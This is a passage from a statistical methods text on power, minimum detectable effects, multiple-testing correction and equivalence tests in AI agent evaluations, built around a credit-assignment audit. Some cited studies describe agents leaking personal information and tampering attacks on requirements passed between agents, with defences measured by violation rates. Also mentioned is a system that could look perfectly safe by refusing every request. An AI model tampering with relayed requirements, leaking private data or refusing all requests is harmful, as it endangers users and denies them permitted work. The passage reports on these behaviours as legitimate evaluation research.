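The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for seven comparisons, which puts each limit about 2.69 standard errors from the estimate. They are also skewed, and the lower limit determines whether a gain is detected, so the standard errors here are based on the distance from the estimate to that limit. They are 2.9 points for the comparison with the original action and 2.0 for the comparison with random selection, which gives MDEs of about 10 and 7 points. The comparison with random selection is more precise, but its estimated effect is less than half as large. The 8.54-point gain over the original action is below its MDE, so its size may be exaggerated even though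 its interval excludes zero.

Zhang later ran a simulation based on the observed variation between trajectories and found a 45% chance of detecting a true 5-point advantage for implicit credit over random selection. The smallest tested effect that could be detected with at least 80% power was 7.5 points, in line with the rough MDE. For a 5-point advantage, the smallest tested sample that gave at least 80% power was 80 failures.

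The simulation gives 99% power for the judge at the same 5-point advantage. However, it adds an advantage even in the nine of 30 trajectories where the judge and the random rule led to the same action at the same turn, so the actual difference had to be zero. Zhang did not determine whether this explains the high power.

Zhang also split the 8.54-point gain into three parts:

- 2.34 points came from selecting turns where the chosen alternatives did better than at the average of the four replayed turns.
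- 3.75 points were the average gain from switching to the chosen alternative, across all four turns.
- 2.45 points arose because re-running the original action worked less well than average at the selected turns.

Only the 2.34 points measure an advantage in selecting the turn, with an interval of −2.80 to 8.65 after adjusting for three comparisons. The estimate is smaller than 3.33 because the random rule happened to pick slightly worse turns than average.

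A narrow interval can mislead when a change affects few decisions. Zhang tested whether including the run's outcome in the prompt used to compute implicit credit improved the choice of turn. Removing it changed recovery by 0.000 points, with an interval from −0.625 to 0.625. But 28 of the 30 trajectories had a difference of exactly zero, 23 of them because both prompts led to the same action at the same turn. The other two differences cancelled out. When Zhang selected from 1,324 turns in the same 30 trajectories and ran new continuations, the interval widened to between −5.000 and 3.125.

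In the original replay, choosing alternatives by their success counts beat taking the first alternative on the list by 7.50 points, with an interval from 0.833 to 16.667. With the wider choice of turns and new continuations, the advantage was 0.83 points, with an interval from −1.250 to 3.750. The first estimate might have been exaggerated, but the available turns and the continuations both changed, so we can't determine the cause of the drop from these two results.

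### A strong correlation can be partly built in

The evidence that the gap tracks likelihood is statistically very strong, but the size of the correlation is partly a consequence of how Zhang defined the gap. The gap includes the credit score, and the credit score includes likelihood. Before scaling and clipping, the logarithm of the score is

$$\log q_t = \frac{\ell_t + g_t}{5}$$

where ℓ is the action's log-probability and g is the change in that log-probability when the prompt includes the run's outcome. Unless g varies a great deal, credit must follow likelihood.

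Leaving out the trajectories with constant contrasts does not solve this problem, because the gap in the other trajectories still includes the credit score. This exclusion lowered the Qwen correlation to 0.675, with an interval from 0.606 to 0.793. For Llama, the correlation is 0.691, with an interval from 0.637 to 0.748.

The remaining overlap is large enough to produce most of the correlation. For standardised values within one trajectory, the Pearson correlation between the gap and likelihood is

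$$r_{\text{gap}} = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{2(1-f)}}$$

Here c is the correlation between credit and likelihood, b is the correlation between the replay contrast and likelihood, and f is the correlation between credit and the contrast. If the contrasts were pure noise, b and f would be about zero and the formula would reduce to c/√2. On the restricted set of trajectories, c was 0.879 for Qwen and 0.932 for Llama, so pure noise would produce correlations of about 0.62 and 0.66, close to the observed 0.675 and 0.691. The formula is only approximate for medians of rank correlations, and because so many contrasts are tied at zero, the rank correlation from noise could be higher than these estimates.

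A correlation of this kind could appear even if implicit credit were perfect. Suppose that credit matched the true effect of every turn, that probable actions really were better, and that credit and likelihood correlated at 0.88. If the replay contrasts had a reliability of 0.25, they would correlate at 0.50 with credit and 0.44 with likelihood. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.44 between the gap and likelihood, about four times the MDE. The study would almost certainly detect this correlation, even though all the error in the gap would come from replay. The correlation would therefore not be a valid measure of bias in the credit score, however high the study's power.

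The data do not fit this example. For Qwen, the median correlation between the contrasts and likelihood was −0.027, with an interval from −0.135 to 0.086, far below 0.44. This correlation is better evidence that credit and measured contribution diverge, because the replay contrast is not defined in terms of likelihood. But its MDE is about 0.16, and it has the same problems with noise and ties as rank fidelity. The claim that implicit credit overrates probable actions therefore depends partly on a much less precise result than the correlation of 0.752.

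The evidence also leaves open the possibility that implicit credit contains some information about contribution. After accounting for likelihood, Zhang found a correlation of −0.004 between credit and the contrasts across 1,768 turns, but that calculation pools turns from different trajectories and uses the same noisy contrasts. A score with poor rank fidelity might also be useful for training. Adding an amount that depends only on what happened before an action can reorder the scores across turns, but it does not change the expected policy gradient, which is the average direction of the training update.

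The shuffled control for Llama cannot show how much of the likelihood correlation arises by construction, because shuffling the credit scores also breaks their link to likelihood. A more informative control would keep the credit scores and replace the replay contrasts with simulated ones in which no action has any effect. The correlation between the resulting gap and likelihood would be the baseline for the observed correlation. Zhang describes but did not run a placebo of this kind for the rank-fidelity comparison, with simulated contrasts that preserve the real data's count structure.

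## What each additional claim costs

The MDEs in earlier sections assume a single test at the 5% level, but few studies run only one. Zhang ran six tests on the errors in the two credit scores, six comparisons between training methods and seven comparisons of recovery after failure. Extra tests on existing trajectories take almost no extra work, but they lower the chance that every test reaches significance and raise the chance that at least one does so by luck.

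### Claims that need every test to succeed

Suppose a team claims that a method helps in each of three environments. To support the claim, the team needs a significant result in all three. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, the probability of getting all three is 0.8³, or 0.51. With six environments, the probability of getting all six is 0.26.

For a claim that depends on three tests to have 80% power overall, each test needs about 93% power, which takes 49% more trajectories per test than 80% power does. With six tests, each needs about 96% power, which takes 79% more.

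Tests that share trajectories are usually correlated, which can raise joint power, the chance that all of them succeed. If each pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, joint power is about 0.61 for three tests and 0.48 for six. But joint power can never be higher than the power of the weakest test, so a claim that depends on a test with 40% power has at most a 40% chance of success.

These tests need no correction to the significance level. The claim is false if even one of the effects is absent, and the test of that effect gives a false positive only 5% of the time.

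### Claims that need only one success

When any one of several results would support the claim, the relevant error rate is the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive among the tests. If k independent tests each use the 5% level and none of the effects exist, this rate is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The table shows how this changes the MDE multiplier and the smallest Spearman correlation a study could reliably detect across 27 trajectories.

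| Tests | Chance that all succeed, at 80% power each | Chance of a false positive without correction | MDE multiplier with Bonferroni | Detectable correlation, 27 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 2.80 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 3.08 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 51% | 14% | 3.24 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 26% | 26% | 3.48 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 7% | 46% | 3.71 | 0.65 |

Correcting for more tests raises the MDE slowly. Going from one test to six raises it by 24%, which takes about 54% more trajectories to offset. Going from six to twelve raises it by only another 7%.

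Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. That test and all the remaining ones are not significant. Equivalently, researchers can multiply the smallest p-value by k, the next by k − 1, and so on, raising any adjusted value that is smaller than the one before it to match that earlier value, and then compare the results with 0.05. Neither method requires the tests to be independent.

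### Holm on the audit's six tests

Zhang tested whether the gap between credit and the replay contrast varied with the type of action, the action's likelihood or the turn's position in the trajectory, using Holm's method to correct for multiple tests. There were six tests, three for each of two credit scores. The last column of the table is a recalculation that treats each score's three tests as a separate family.

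| Score | Gap tested against | Raw p | Holm factor | Adjusted p, one family of six | Adjusted p, two families of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit credit | Action type | 0.0001 | 6 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Judge | Action type | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Implicit credit | Likelihood | 0.0002 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| Judge | Turn position | 0.0194 | 3 | 0.0582 | 0.0388 |
| Judge | Likelihood | 0.0444 | 2 | 0.0888 | 0.0444 |
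| Implicit credit | Turn position | 0.3014 | 1 | 0.3014 | 0.3014 |

(In the second row, 5 × 0.0001 is 0.0005, which Holm's method raises to match the 0.0006 above it.)

Five of the raw p-values are below 0.05, but only three remain below it after Holm's correction. Bonferroni's correction would have left the same three, but the adjusted p-value for the judge and turn position would have been 0.116 instead of Holm's 0.058.

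Two of the results depend on how researchers define the family. If each score had its own family, all three of the judge's tests would be significant. But each family would also have its own 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one false positive among the six tests could reach about 10%. Either definition is defensible, but a researcher who chose between them after seeing these p-values could pick whichever gave the preferred result. Zhang specified the family of six in advance.

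Correcting for multiple tests also raises the minimum useful sample size. The sign test could have detected the likelihood result with six trajectories, but correcting for six tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0083. The test then needs eight trajectories, which give a p-value of 0.0078 if all eight correlations are positive. The number of shuffles similarly limits permutation tests: with 100 shuffles, a p-value computed in the usual way cannot be smaller than 1/101, or 0.0099, so no result could pass the corrected threshold.

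Both corrections are stricter than necessary when tests are positively correlated. In Zhang's simulation of 1,000 datasets with no true alignment, Holm's method was applied to two scores. One score gave a false positive in 30 datasets and the other in 27. Both gave false positives in 18 datasets, so 39 datasets had at least one. The family-wise error rate was 3.9%, below the permitted 5%.

### How much correction raises the MDE

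For planning, 0.05/k is the safe level with Holm's method, because any of the tests might have the smallest p-value. The MDE is lower in practice if some of the other effects are large. With six tests on 27 trajectories, the MDE is between 0.53 (if the other five tests have already succeeded) and 0.62.

The same multiplier applies to a median of correlations within trajectories. In the earlier example with 27 trajectories of 40 turns, six tests would raise the MDE from 0.15 to 0.18.

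Correcting for multiple tests raises the minimum detectable effect (MDE) much more when the sample is tiny. Zhang's training comparisons use three seeds per method, and correcting for six tests raises their one-sided MDEs from 7.8–36.4 points to 19.3–89.7 points. Each MDE becomes about 2.5 times as large because the t distribution has heavy tails at this sample size, whereas in a large sample it would grow by only 30%.

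The MDE of 89.7 points is for a test of whether inverted credit produces worse agents than implicit credit. Agents trained on implicit credit succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average, so inverted credit could not have lowered the success rate by 89.7 points. The test had almost no chance of detecting a real drop at the corrected significance level, and little chance at the uncorrected one. The correction did not change the conclusions, because the smallest raw p-value among the six comparisons was 0.25.

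Correcting for seven recovery comparisons also reduced power. With the correction, the chance of detecting a 5-point advantage for implicit credit over random selection was 45%. A rough normal approximation suggests it would have been about 73% without the correction.

Zhang later added recovery results for smaller numbers of continuations, which made a separate family of 28 comparisons. The 8.54-point gain over the original action appears in both families, with the same data and estimate, but the lower limit of its interval falls from 0.6 to 0.2 points in the larger family.

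### Subgroups and interactions

Splitting a sample reduces power more than adding a test does. A subgroup with half of the trajectories has a standard error, and therefore an MDE, √2 (about 1.41) times as large. The difference between two halves combines the errors of both, so its MDE is twice that of the full sample. Detecting a difference between halves as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many trajectories. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, it takes sixteen times as many.

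Splitting the sample raises the minimum detectable effect (MDE) slightly more for rank correlations, because Fisher's formula subtracts three observations from each group. Splitting 27 trajectories into groups of 13 and 14 gives MDEs of 0.72 and 0.70. The two correlations would have to be about 0.56 and −0.56 for an 80% chance of showing that they differ.

Unequal group sizes make a comparison even less precise. Zhang had planned to test an interaction with trajectory length but treated it as untestable. Of the 50 Qwen trajectories, 42 fell in the longest category, and only two and three remained in the two shorter ones. For an average over trajectories, the MDE for comparing 42 with 5 would be more than three times the MDE for all 47 together.

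*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) has a similar imbalance. It tested whether 15 computer-use agents disclose personal information to people who should not receive it. Each agent attempted the same 117 scenarios. In 75, a vague request could lead the agent to share too much; in 24, the content was unsuitable for the recipient; and in 18, private items appeared next to the relevant ones on the screen.

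When two agents attempt the same scenarios, the precision of the comparison depends on how often only one of them leaks. If this happens in 20% of scenarios, the MDE for the difference between their leakage rates is about 12 percentage points over all 117 scenarios and 14 points over the group of 75. For the groups of 24 and 18, the formula gives about 26 and 30 points. But the two rates can differ by at most 20 points in this case, so neither of the smaller groups could reliably show any difference between the agents.

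Goel and Gurevych treat comparisons between the three failure modes as descriptive because, they say, the modes overlap, with about 30% of scenarios plausibly fitting more than one. The group sizes are another reason to treat these comparisons as descriptive. The main comparison across agents is much better supported. Among the agents that included the required information in more than 75% of scenarios, leakage ranged from 14.0% to 98.3% of the runs in which they attempted the task. Even correcting for all 105 possible pairs of agents would raise the MDE by only about 55%. However, the scenarios were developed from 28 starting ideas, so they may be less independent than their number suggests.

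Splitting a human sample into subgroups can also weaken the standard used to judge a model. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 language models to answer a workplace survey in the role of real employees, then compared their answers with those of 263 people in Lithuania, 76% of them women. With two equal groups, a sample of this size would have an MDE of about 0.35 standard deviations. The 76:24 split raises it to about 0.40, and testing for gender differences on all 12 of the survey's subscales with a Bonferroni correction would raise it to about 0.54.

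Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report a median MDE of 0.45 across the demographic contrasts they tested in the human data, and 81% of these contrasts had too little power to detect effects below 0.3. When they changed only the gender in an employee's profile, the models' answers moved by 0.06 standard deviations. The human data do not support a gender effect, but one several times larger than 0.06 could easily have gone undetected, so the human data are a poor guide to whether the models respond too much or too little to gender.

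### Choosing a primary endpoint

If an evaluation has a single primary endpoint, the test of its main claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The endpoint should measure what the claim is about, be available for most trajectories, and have a minimum detectable effect no larger than the smallest effect that would matter.

One objection is that researchers can pick an endpoint because it is easy to pass. For the Llama model, Zhang's only primary endpoint was the likelihood correlation, which arises partly from how the gap is defined. Zhang named it in advance, so the Llama results could not influence the choice, but this did not make the test demanding.

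A second endpoint can guard against a system scoring well on the first without being useful. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent reads a user's request and passes its requirements to other agents. They tested whether cryptographically signing the list of requirements prevents tampering on the way. Their primary safety endpoint was the share of runs that carried out a decision violating a requirement. A system could score perfectly by refusing every request, so they also measured how often it carried out a decision that met all the requirements.

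With Qwen3-8B, signed lists cut violations under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. The interval for the difference, 51.4 to 69.4 points, implies an MDE of about 13 points at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues found no detectable loss of usefulness compared with structured but unsigned messages, but the estimate of −0.4 points had an interval from −14.2 to 13.3 and an implied MDE of about 20 points. The study therefore gives very strong evidence that signed lists improve safety but does not rule out a 14-point loss of usefulness. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, signed lists reduced usefulness by 28.7 points.

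Chen and colleagues preregistered which tests they would group together for Holm's correction and left some comparisons untested. Without an attack, signed lists did slightly worse than structured messages with two of the models, with violation rates of 11.1% against 2.8% and 16.7% against 8.3%. These percentages are consistent with groups of 36 runs, which would make each gap only three runs. Adding these comparisons to a group would have made the other tests in it stricter and probably wouldn't have given a clear answer. Chen and colleagues also report the detection of altered signed messages only as a sanity check, because the cryptography guarantees it.

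### Alternatives for several claims

If the claims have a natural order of importance, researchers can test them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% as long as they fix the order in advance. The MDE multiplier stays at 2.80 for every test, but a later claim can succeed only if all the earlier ones do.

The order strongly affects which results count as significant. If Zhang had tested the six relationships in the order of the table above, the first five would have been significant, two more than with Holm's method. If the relationship between implicit credit and turn position had come first, its p-value of 0.3014 would have ended the procedure, and none of the other five could have been declared significant. A fixed order suits a study whose later claims make sense only if the first is true. For example, a study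 might first test whether a score is aligned with the replay contrast at all, then test whether it adds to a baseline.

Holm's method is the better choice when no claim clearly comes first. Keeping the family small still helps. Cutting it from six tests to three lowers the minimum detectable effect under Bonferroni by about 7%, as much as running about 16% more trajectories would.

A multilevel model is useful when the question is how one effect varies over many similar groups, such as task types. It estimates all the groups together and pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. In a simple model, the fraction of a group's deviation from the average that remains is

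$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}$$

τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups, and SE is the standard error for one group. Suppose τ is 5 points and SE is 10 points. Then w is 0.2, so a group that appears to be 20 points above the average is estimated to be 4 points above it. If τ and the average are well known, the standard error falls from 10 points to about 4.5.

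This counteracts the exaggeration that comes from picking out the most extreme group, but it doesn't guarantee a 5% family-wise error rate. It also needs enough groups to estimate τ, and Goel and Gurevych's three failure modes would be too few without good outside information. The model is unsuitable for pooling endpoints as different as safety and usefulness, since there is no reason to expect similar effects on them.

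### Objections to correction

Some statisticians reject routine adjustment for multiple tests. They argue that the evidence for one relationship does not change because a researcher also tested five others, and that the choice of which tests to group into a family is arbitrary. Splitting the six tests above into families by score changes whether two of them are significant, which supports the second point.

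This is a good reason not to correct for every test in a paper, but it is less convincing when any one of several results would support the same claim. A researcher who claims that credit scores have systematic errors, and would accept any of the six tests as proof, has up to six chances to be wrong. Researchers can treat separate questions as separate families if they report all of them. Zhang does this for analyses of two, three, six, seven and 28 comparisons, and points out that correcting within one family does not control errors across the whole project.

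Another objection is that correction can hide real secondary effects. The judge's errors may well vary with turn position, although the adjusted p-value of 0.058 narrowly misses the threshold. Correction changes only whether the result counts as significant, so the estimate can still be reported descriptively, and a new study can make the effect its primary endpoint. If the original test was two-sided, its raw p-value of 0.0194 corresponds to an estimate about 2.34 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is that large, a new study of the same size would have a 65% chance of detecting it without correction, and would need about 44% more trajectories to reach 80% power. The new study should include more than that, because the first estimate may be exaggerated.

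## What an imprecise estimate can and cannot show

Researchers who plan a follow-up study around a significant result need to know how much the first estimate is likely to exaggerate the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend a design analysis. The researcher assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the study many times with the same standard error, and looks only at the repetitions that reach significance. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of these repetitions whose estimates have the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or average Type M error, is the average absolute size of their estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

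### Errors of sign and size

If the true effect equals one standard error, as in the earlier example of two agents whose true success rates differ by 10 points, the power is 17%. A study then has a 16.9% chance of a significant result in the right direction and a 0.15% chance of one in the wrong direction, so just under 1% of significant results have the wrong sign.

For a true effect of δ standard errors, the average significant estimate in the right direction is

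$$\delta + \frac{\varphi(1.96-\delta)}{1-\Phi(1.96-\delta)}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. With δ = 1, this is 1 + 0.252/0.169, or 2.49, which matches the two-and-a-half-fold exaggeration in that example. Even the smallest significant estimate is nearly double the truth.

Confidence intervals also become less reliable when researchers look only at significant results. The last column of the table gives the share of those results whose nominal 95% interval contains the true effect.

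| True effect (standard errors) | Power | Wrong sign, among significant results | Exaggeration ratio | Intervals containing the truth, among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 39% | 23 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 | 84% |
| 2.0 | 52% | under 0.1% | 1.4 | 95% |
| 2.8 | 80% | under 0.1% | 1.1 | 97% |

Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, while sign errors are rare unless power is below about 10%.

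Even with a large sample, a significant estimate can have the wrong sign or be much too large if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. The p-value was 0.015, which implies a standard error of 3.3 points. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth change it by less than 2 points, so Gelman and Carlin assumed a true difference of at most 1 point. If the true difference is 1 point, a significant result from this design has a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and is on average eight times the true size. If it is 0.3 points, the chance of a wrong sign is about 40% and a significant result is on average about 25 times the true size.

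The assumed effect has to come from outside the study. Using the study's own significant estimate would build the exaggeration into the calculation, and so would using an estimate from a small pilot. Finding an outside value is hard in agent research because a new credit score or training method has few earlier measurements. A range of assumed effects then reflects the uncertainty better than a single value.

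Both error rates also depend on the significance threshold. If all estimates were counted, not just the significant ones, they would average exactly one standard error in the worked case. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not normally use these tools because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of the method, recommends keeping the test but changing the null hypothesis. If an effect of exactly zero is implausible, researchers can test whether the effect exceeds a stated minimum. This addresses the concern about trivial effects, but a significant estimate from a small study will still tend to be too large.

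### A significant estimate for Llama

In Zhang's audit, the median rank fidelity of implicit credit for the Llama model was −0.043 over 21 trajectories, with an interval from −0.125 to −0.016. The interval excludes zero, which would mean that implicit credit tends to put turns in slightly the wrong order.

There are reasons to doubt this. The interval's width implies a standard error of 0.028, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The interval excludes zero because it is lopsided, extending 0.082 below the estimate but only 0.027 above it. The two-level formula gives a standard error of about 0.047 for 21 trajectories of 35 turns, even if every trajectory has the same true correlation. So either the Llama correlations cluster unusually tightly around their median, or the interval is too narrow by chance.

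The bootstrap interval is also slightly too narrow at this sample size. With 21 trajectories, its limits are the 7th and 15th smallest correlations, and an interval between them contains the true median in 92.2% of studies. An upper limit of −0.016 means that at least 15 of the 21 correlations were negative. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.078 if exactly 15 were negative and 0.027 if 16 were, so the apparent finding could depend on the sign of a single trajectory's correlation.

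A design analysis gives further reason for caution. If Llama's true median were 0.019, the estimate for Qwen, and the standard error were 0.047, only about 7% of such studies would reach significance, and about 13% of those would have the wrong sign. These percentages are only an illustration, because the Qwen estimate is itself too imprecise to be a good external value.

Zhang made no claim based on the negative sign. Under the pre-registered rule, any overlap between the score's interval and that of its shuffled control counted as a failure to show an effect. The control's median was −0.010 (interval −0.102 to 0.024), so the two intervals overlap across most of their range. The signs of credit and contrast agreed in 44.9% of 301 comparisons (interval 39.3% to 50.5%), which is also consistent with chance.

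Requiring that two intervals not overlap is a strict criterion, and Zhang points out that it is not a test of the difference. Two independent estimates with equal standard errors differ significantly when they are at least 2.77 standard errors apart, but their 95% intervals overlap until they are 3.92 apart. Requiring no overlap therefore amounts to testing the difference at about the 0.6% level, which raises the MDE by 29%. The stricter rule probably made no difference here, because the two medians are 0.033 apart and the standard error of that gap is about 0.043 if their errors are independent.

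Zhang also calculated the correlation between implicit credit and the replay contrast after accounting for the action's likelihood. Across 792 Llama turns, the Pearson version was −0.086, with a p-value of 0.015, and the Spearman version was −0.019, with a p-value of 0.591. A few turns with large contrasts can strongly influence the Pearson correlation, which may explain the disagreement. Zhang gives three reasons for making no confirmatory claim from the smaller p-value:

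- The recalculation was not pre-registered.
- The two estimators disagree.
- The missing turns come disproportionately from the longest trajectories, so the selection of turns could have produced the correlation.

The p-value of 0.015 also matches a calculation that treats the 792 turns as independent. With about 28 turns per trajectory, an intracluster correlation of only 0.02 would raise the p-value to 0.05.

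### What a null result permits

A non-significant result shows that the data are compatible with no effect. Researchers need the confidence interval to find out which effects the data are incompatible with. They can't use the MDE for this because it describes the design and does not depend on the estimate.

For a positive estimate, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors, while the MDE is 2.80 standard errors. The limit is therefore above the MDE only when the estimate is more than 0.84 standard errors above zero. In Zhang's audit, the rank fidelity of implicit credit for Qwen has an MDE of about 0.14. Reading that as an upper bound would be too cautious, because the estimate of 0.019 is so close to zero that the interval excludes anything above 0.081. (This limit applies only to the correlation with the noisy contrasts.) The same reading would be much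 too confident for the advantage of implicit credit over random selection in recovering from failures, where the MDE is about 7 points but the interval extends to 13.3.

In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) interpret a null result by which effect sizes the intervals exclude. They studied ICLR, a machine-learning conference where area chairs decide on papers with borderline review scores. Among 10,416 such papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than other papers with the same scores. The gap could be due to bias, but area chairs might also notice differences in quality that the scores miss.

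To distinguish these explanations, Ibrahim and colleagues looked at what happened to the papers later. If area chairs had held some authors to a higher standard, those authors' papers should have done better afterwards than other papers with the same scores, among both accepted and rejected papers. The pre-registered analysis included 27 tests covering institutional prestige, country and gender. After correction for multiple tests, none showed a difference in later outcomes that matched the gap in acceptance.

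This null result supports different claims for different groups. For prestige and country, the intervals for later citations exclude a disparity of more than about 0.06 standard deviations in the direction that would indicate a higher standard. The gender result was also non-significant, so p-values alone would not distinguish it from the other two, but Ibrahim and colleagues call it inconclusive.

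Even the narrow intervals do not rule out one form of bias, and Ibrahim and colleagues call the null result "not an exoneration". Area chairs may have used an institution's reputation to predict quality, which double-blind review is meant to prevent. The acceptance gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors were identifiable from a preprint and 0.2 points for the rest. If the area chairs' predictions were accurate, later outcomes would show no disparity, even with more data.

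### Testing for equivalence

A confidence interval that contains only values close to zero suggests that the effect is negligible, and researchers can test this formally with an equivalence test. They first choose a margin Δ, the largest effect they consider negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least Δ in either direction. They reject it at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided 5% tests, one against −Δ and one against Δ.

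If the true effect is zero, the power of this test is approximately

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} - 1.645\right) - 1$$

An equivalence test needs a margin of 2.93 standard errors for 80% power, slightly more than the MDE. The two-agent study, with 50 runs each and a standard error of 10 points, could therefore reliably establish equivalence only within about 29 points. Establishing it within 5 points would take about 1,700 runs per agent if both agents succeed half the time, and more if their success rates differ slightly.

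*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) planned for such a test. PRIME is software that lets an agent report a conclusion only if recorded checks justify it. An optional guidance feature directs the agent to checks that could still justify a stronger conclusion. The study scored the justified conclusions from 0 to 100 and treated 6.16 points as the smallest gain from guidance that would matter. This was a fifth of the gap on development tasks between the unguided agent and a planner given the combinations of checks that would succeed.

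The planned equivalence test had a power of 0.708 at zero effect, below the registered requirement of 0.8, so Khosravi and Huo drew no conclusion about equivalence, as they had decided in advance. Under the normal approximation above, a power of 0.708 implies a standard error of about 2.3 points. The shortfall was modest, since by the same approximation about 18% more groups of tasks would have raised the power to 0.8.

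They still compared the intervals with the chosen minimum gain of 6.16 points. For their main model, Qwen2.5-32B, guidance improved the score in all eight combinations of budget and task type, and no interval extended below 10.1 points. This shows that the gain exceeds the minimum, which is a stronger result than showing that it exceeds zero. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were between 0.6 and 3.1 points, and all eight 95% intervals ended below 6.16, which excludes a gain of the chosen size for that model.

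If those intervals are roughly symmetric, they also lie above −6.16, and each would have passed a standard equivalence test. Low power makes an equivalence test likely to fail, but the chance of falsely declaring equivalence stays at or below 5%. The registered rule was therefore stricter than error control requires. Keeping to it was still reasonable, because a researcher who drops a rule after seeing favourable intervals could do the same with any other rule.

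None of Zhang's comparisons with random selection would pass an equivalence test at the audit's practical margin of 5 points. The upper limits were 13.3 points for implicit credit and for the model's confidence, and 9.0 for the judge. (These intervals are wider than 90% because they allow for seven comparisons, but ordinary 90% intervals would probably also extend past 5 points, given estimates of 3.3 to 3.5.)

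A threshold applied to the estimate alone cannot replace an equivalence test. In the separate training pilot, one of Zhang's rules was to stop if the final difference was below 3 points and there had been no stable gap of at least 3 points. The interval for the final difference implies a standard error of about 4.4 points, so if information about the outcome really improved success by 5 points, the estimate would fall between −3 and 3 about 29% of the time. The observed difference of −1.56 points met the condition for stopping. However, the change in sign since the earlier measurement met another rule's condition for continuing. Zhang had not said which rule took precedence and did not claim that the two training methods were equivalent.

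### Power calculated after the study

Power calculated from the observed effect adds no information, as explained earlier, but some researchers still use it to interpret null results. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after an experiment. Advocates reason that if this "observed power" is high and the test finds no significant effect, the effect is probably absent.

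In an ordinary normal test, the p-value determines observed power. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.20 always gives an observed power of 25%, a p-value of 0.05 gives 50%, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 73%. A non-significant result therefore has an observed power of about 50% or less, however many trajectories the study included.

Comparing two null results by their observed power leads to the wrong conclusion. A study with a p-value of 0.06 has an observed power of 47%, and one with a p-value of 0.60 has 8%. By this reasoning, the first study better supports the null hypothesis, since it had more power and still found no significant effect. But its smaller p-value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

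Hoenig and Heisey extend the criticism to the detectable effect, which is an MDE calculated from the standard error after the study. The detectable effect doesn't depend on the estimate, so it doesn't simply restate the p-value, but it is a mistake to treat it as an upper bound on the true effect. Suppose two studies both find a difference of 10 points, with standard errors of 6 and 10. Their MDEs are 17 and 28 points, so the first study appears to give better evidence that the effect is small. But the first study has stronger evidence against zero effect, with a p-value of 0.10 compared with 0.32 for the second, and its 95% interval extends to 22 points, above its MDE of 17.

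Researchers make the same mistake when they declare equivalence because a result is non-significant and the study had 80% power to detect the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points. A study with a standard error of 1.7 points and an estimate of 3 points meets both conditions. A much larger study with a standard error of 0.5 points and an estimate of 1 point does not, because its estimate is significantly different from zero. An equivalence test correctly gives the opposite answers, establishing equivalence in the larger study but not in the smaller one.

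Hoenig and Heisey conclude that once researchers have a confidence interval, power calculations add nothing. The interval already shows which effects the data exclude, and values inside it remain possible even if the study had high power to detect them. Zhang did not report an MDE with the Llama estimates, and on this view it would have been redundant.

The argument is convincing for null results with reliable intervals, but it does not cover every calculation made after a study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier warnings against extending the criticism of observed power to all power analyses done after data collection. Gelman and Carlin agree with the criticism but still recommend a design analysis after a significant result, because it uses an effect size from outside the study. The analysis can show that the estimate is likely exaggerated,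 which the interval does not correct. If the true effect is one standard error, for example, 16% of the intervals around significant estimates exclude it.

An MDE based on the design can also help researchers judge whether an interval is credible. The width of the Llama interval implies an MDE of about 0.08, while the two-level formula gives 0.13 with no true spread and 0.17 with a spread of 0.15. The formula's assumptions may not hold for these data, but a gap this large is a good reason to check the interval before concluding from it that the effect is not zero.

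## Reporting estimates that lack power

Zhang's amended plan for the Llama model required an MDE beside every descriptive estimate. Zhang had prepared MDEs for 25 and 30 trajectories, but only 21 remained after exclusions, so the paper gives no MDE for these estimates. Zhang lists this in an appendix as an unmet requirement and notes that the MDE for 21 trajectories would be larger than the one for 25. In the same appendix, Zhang acknowledges never checking how the conclusions would change with a threshold other than 0.30.

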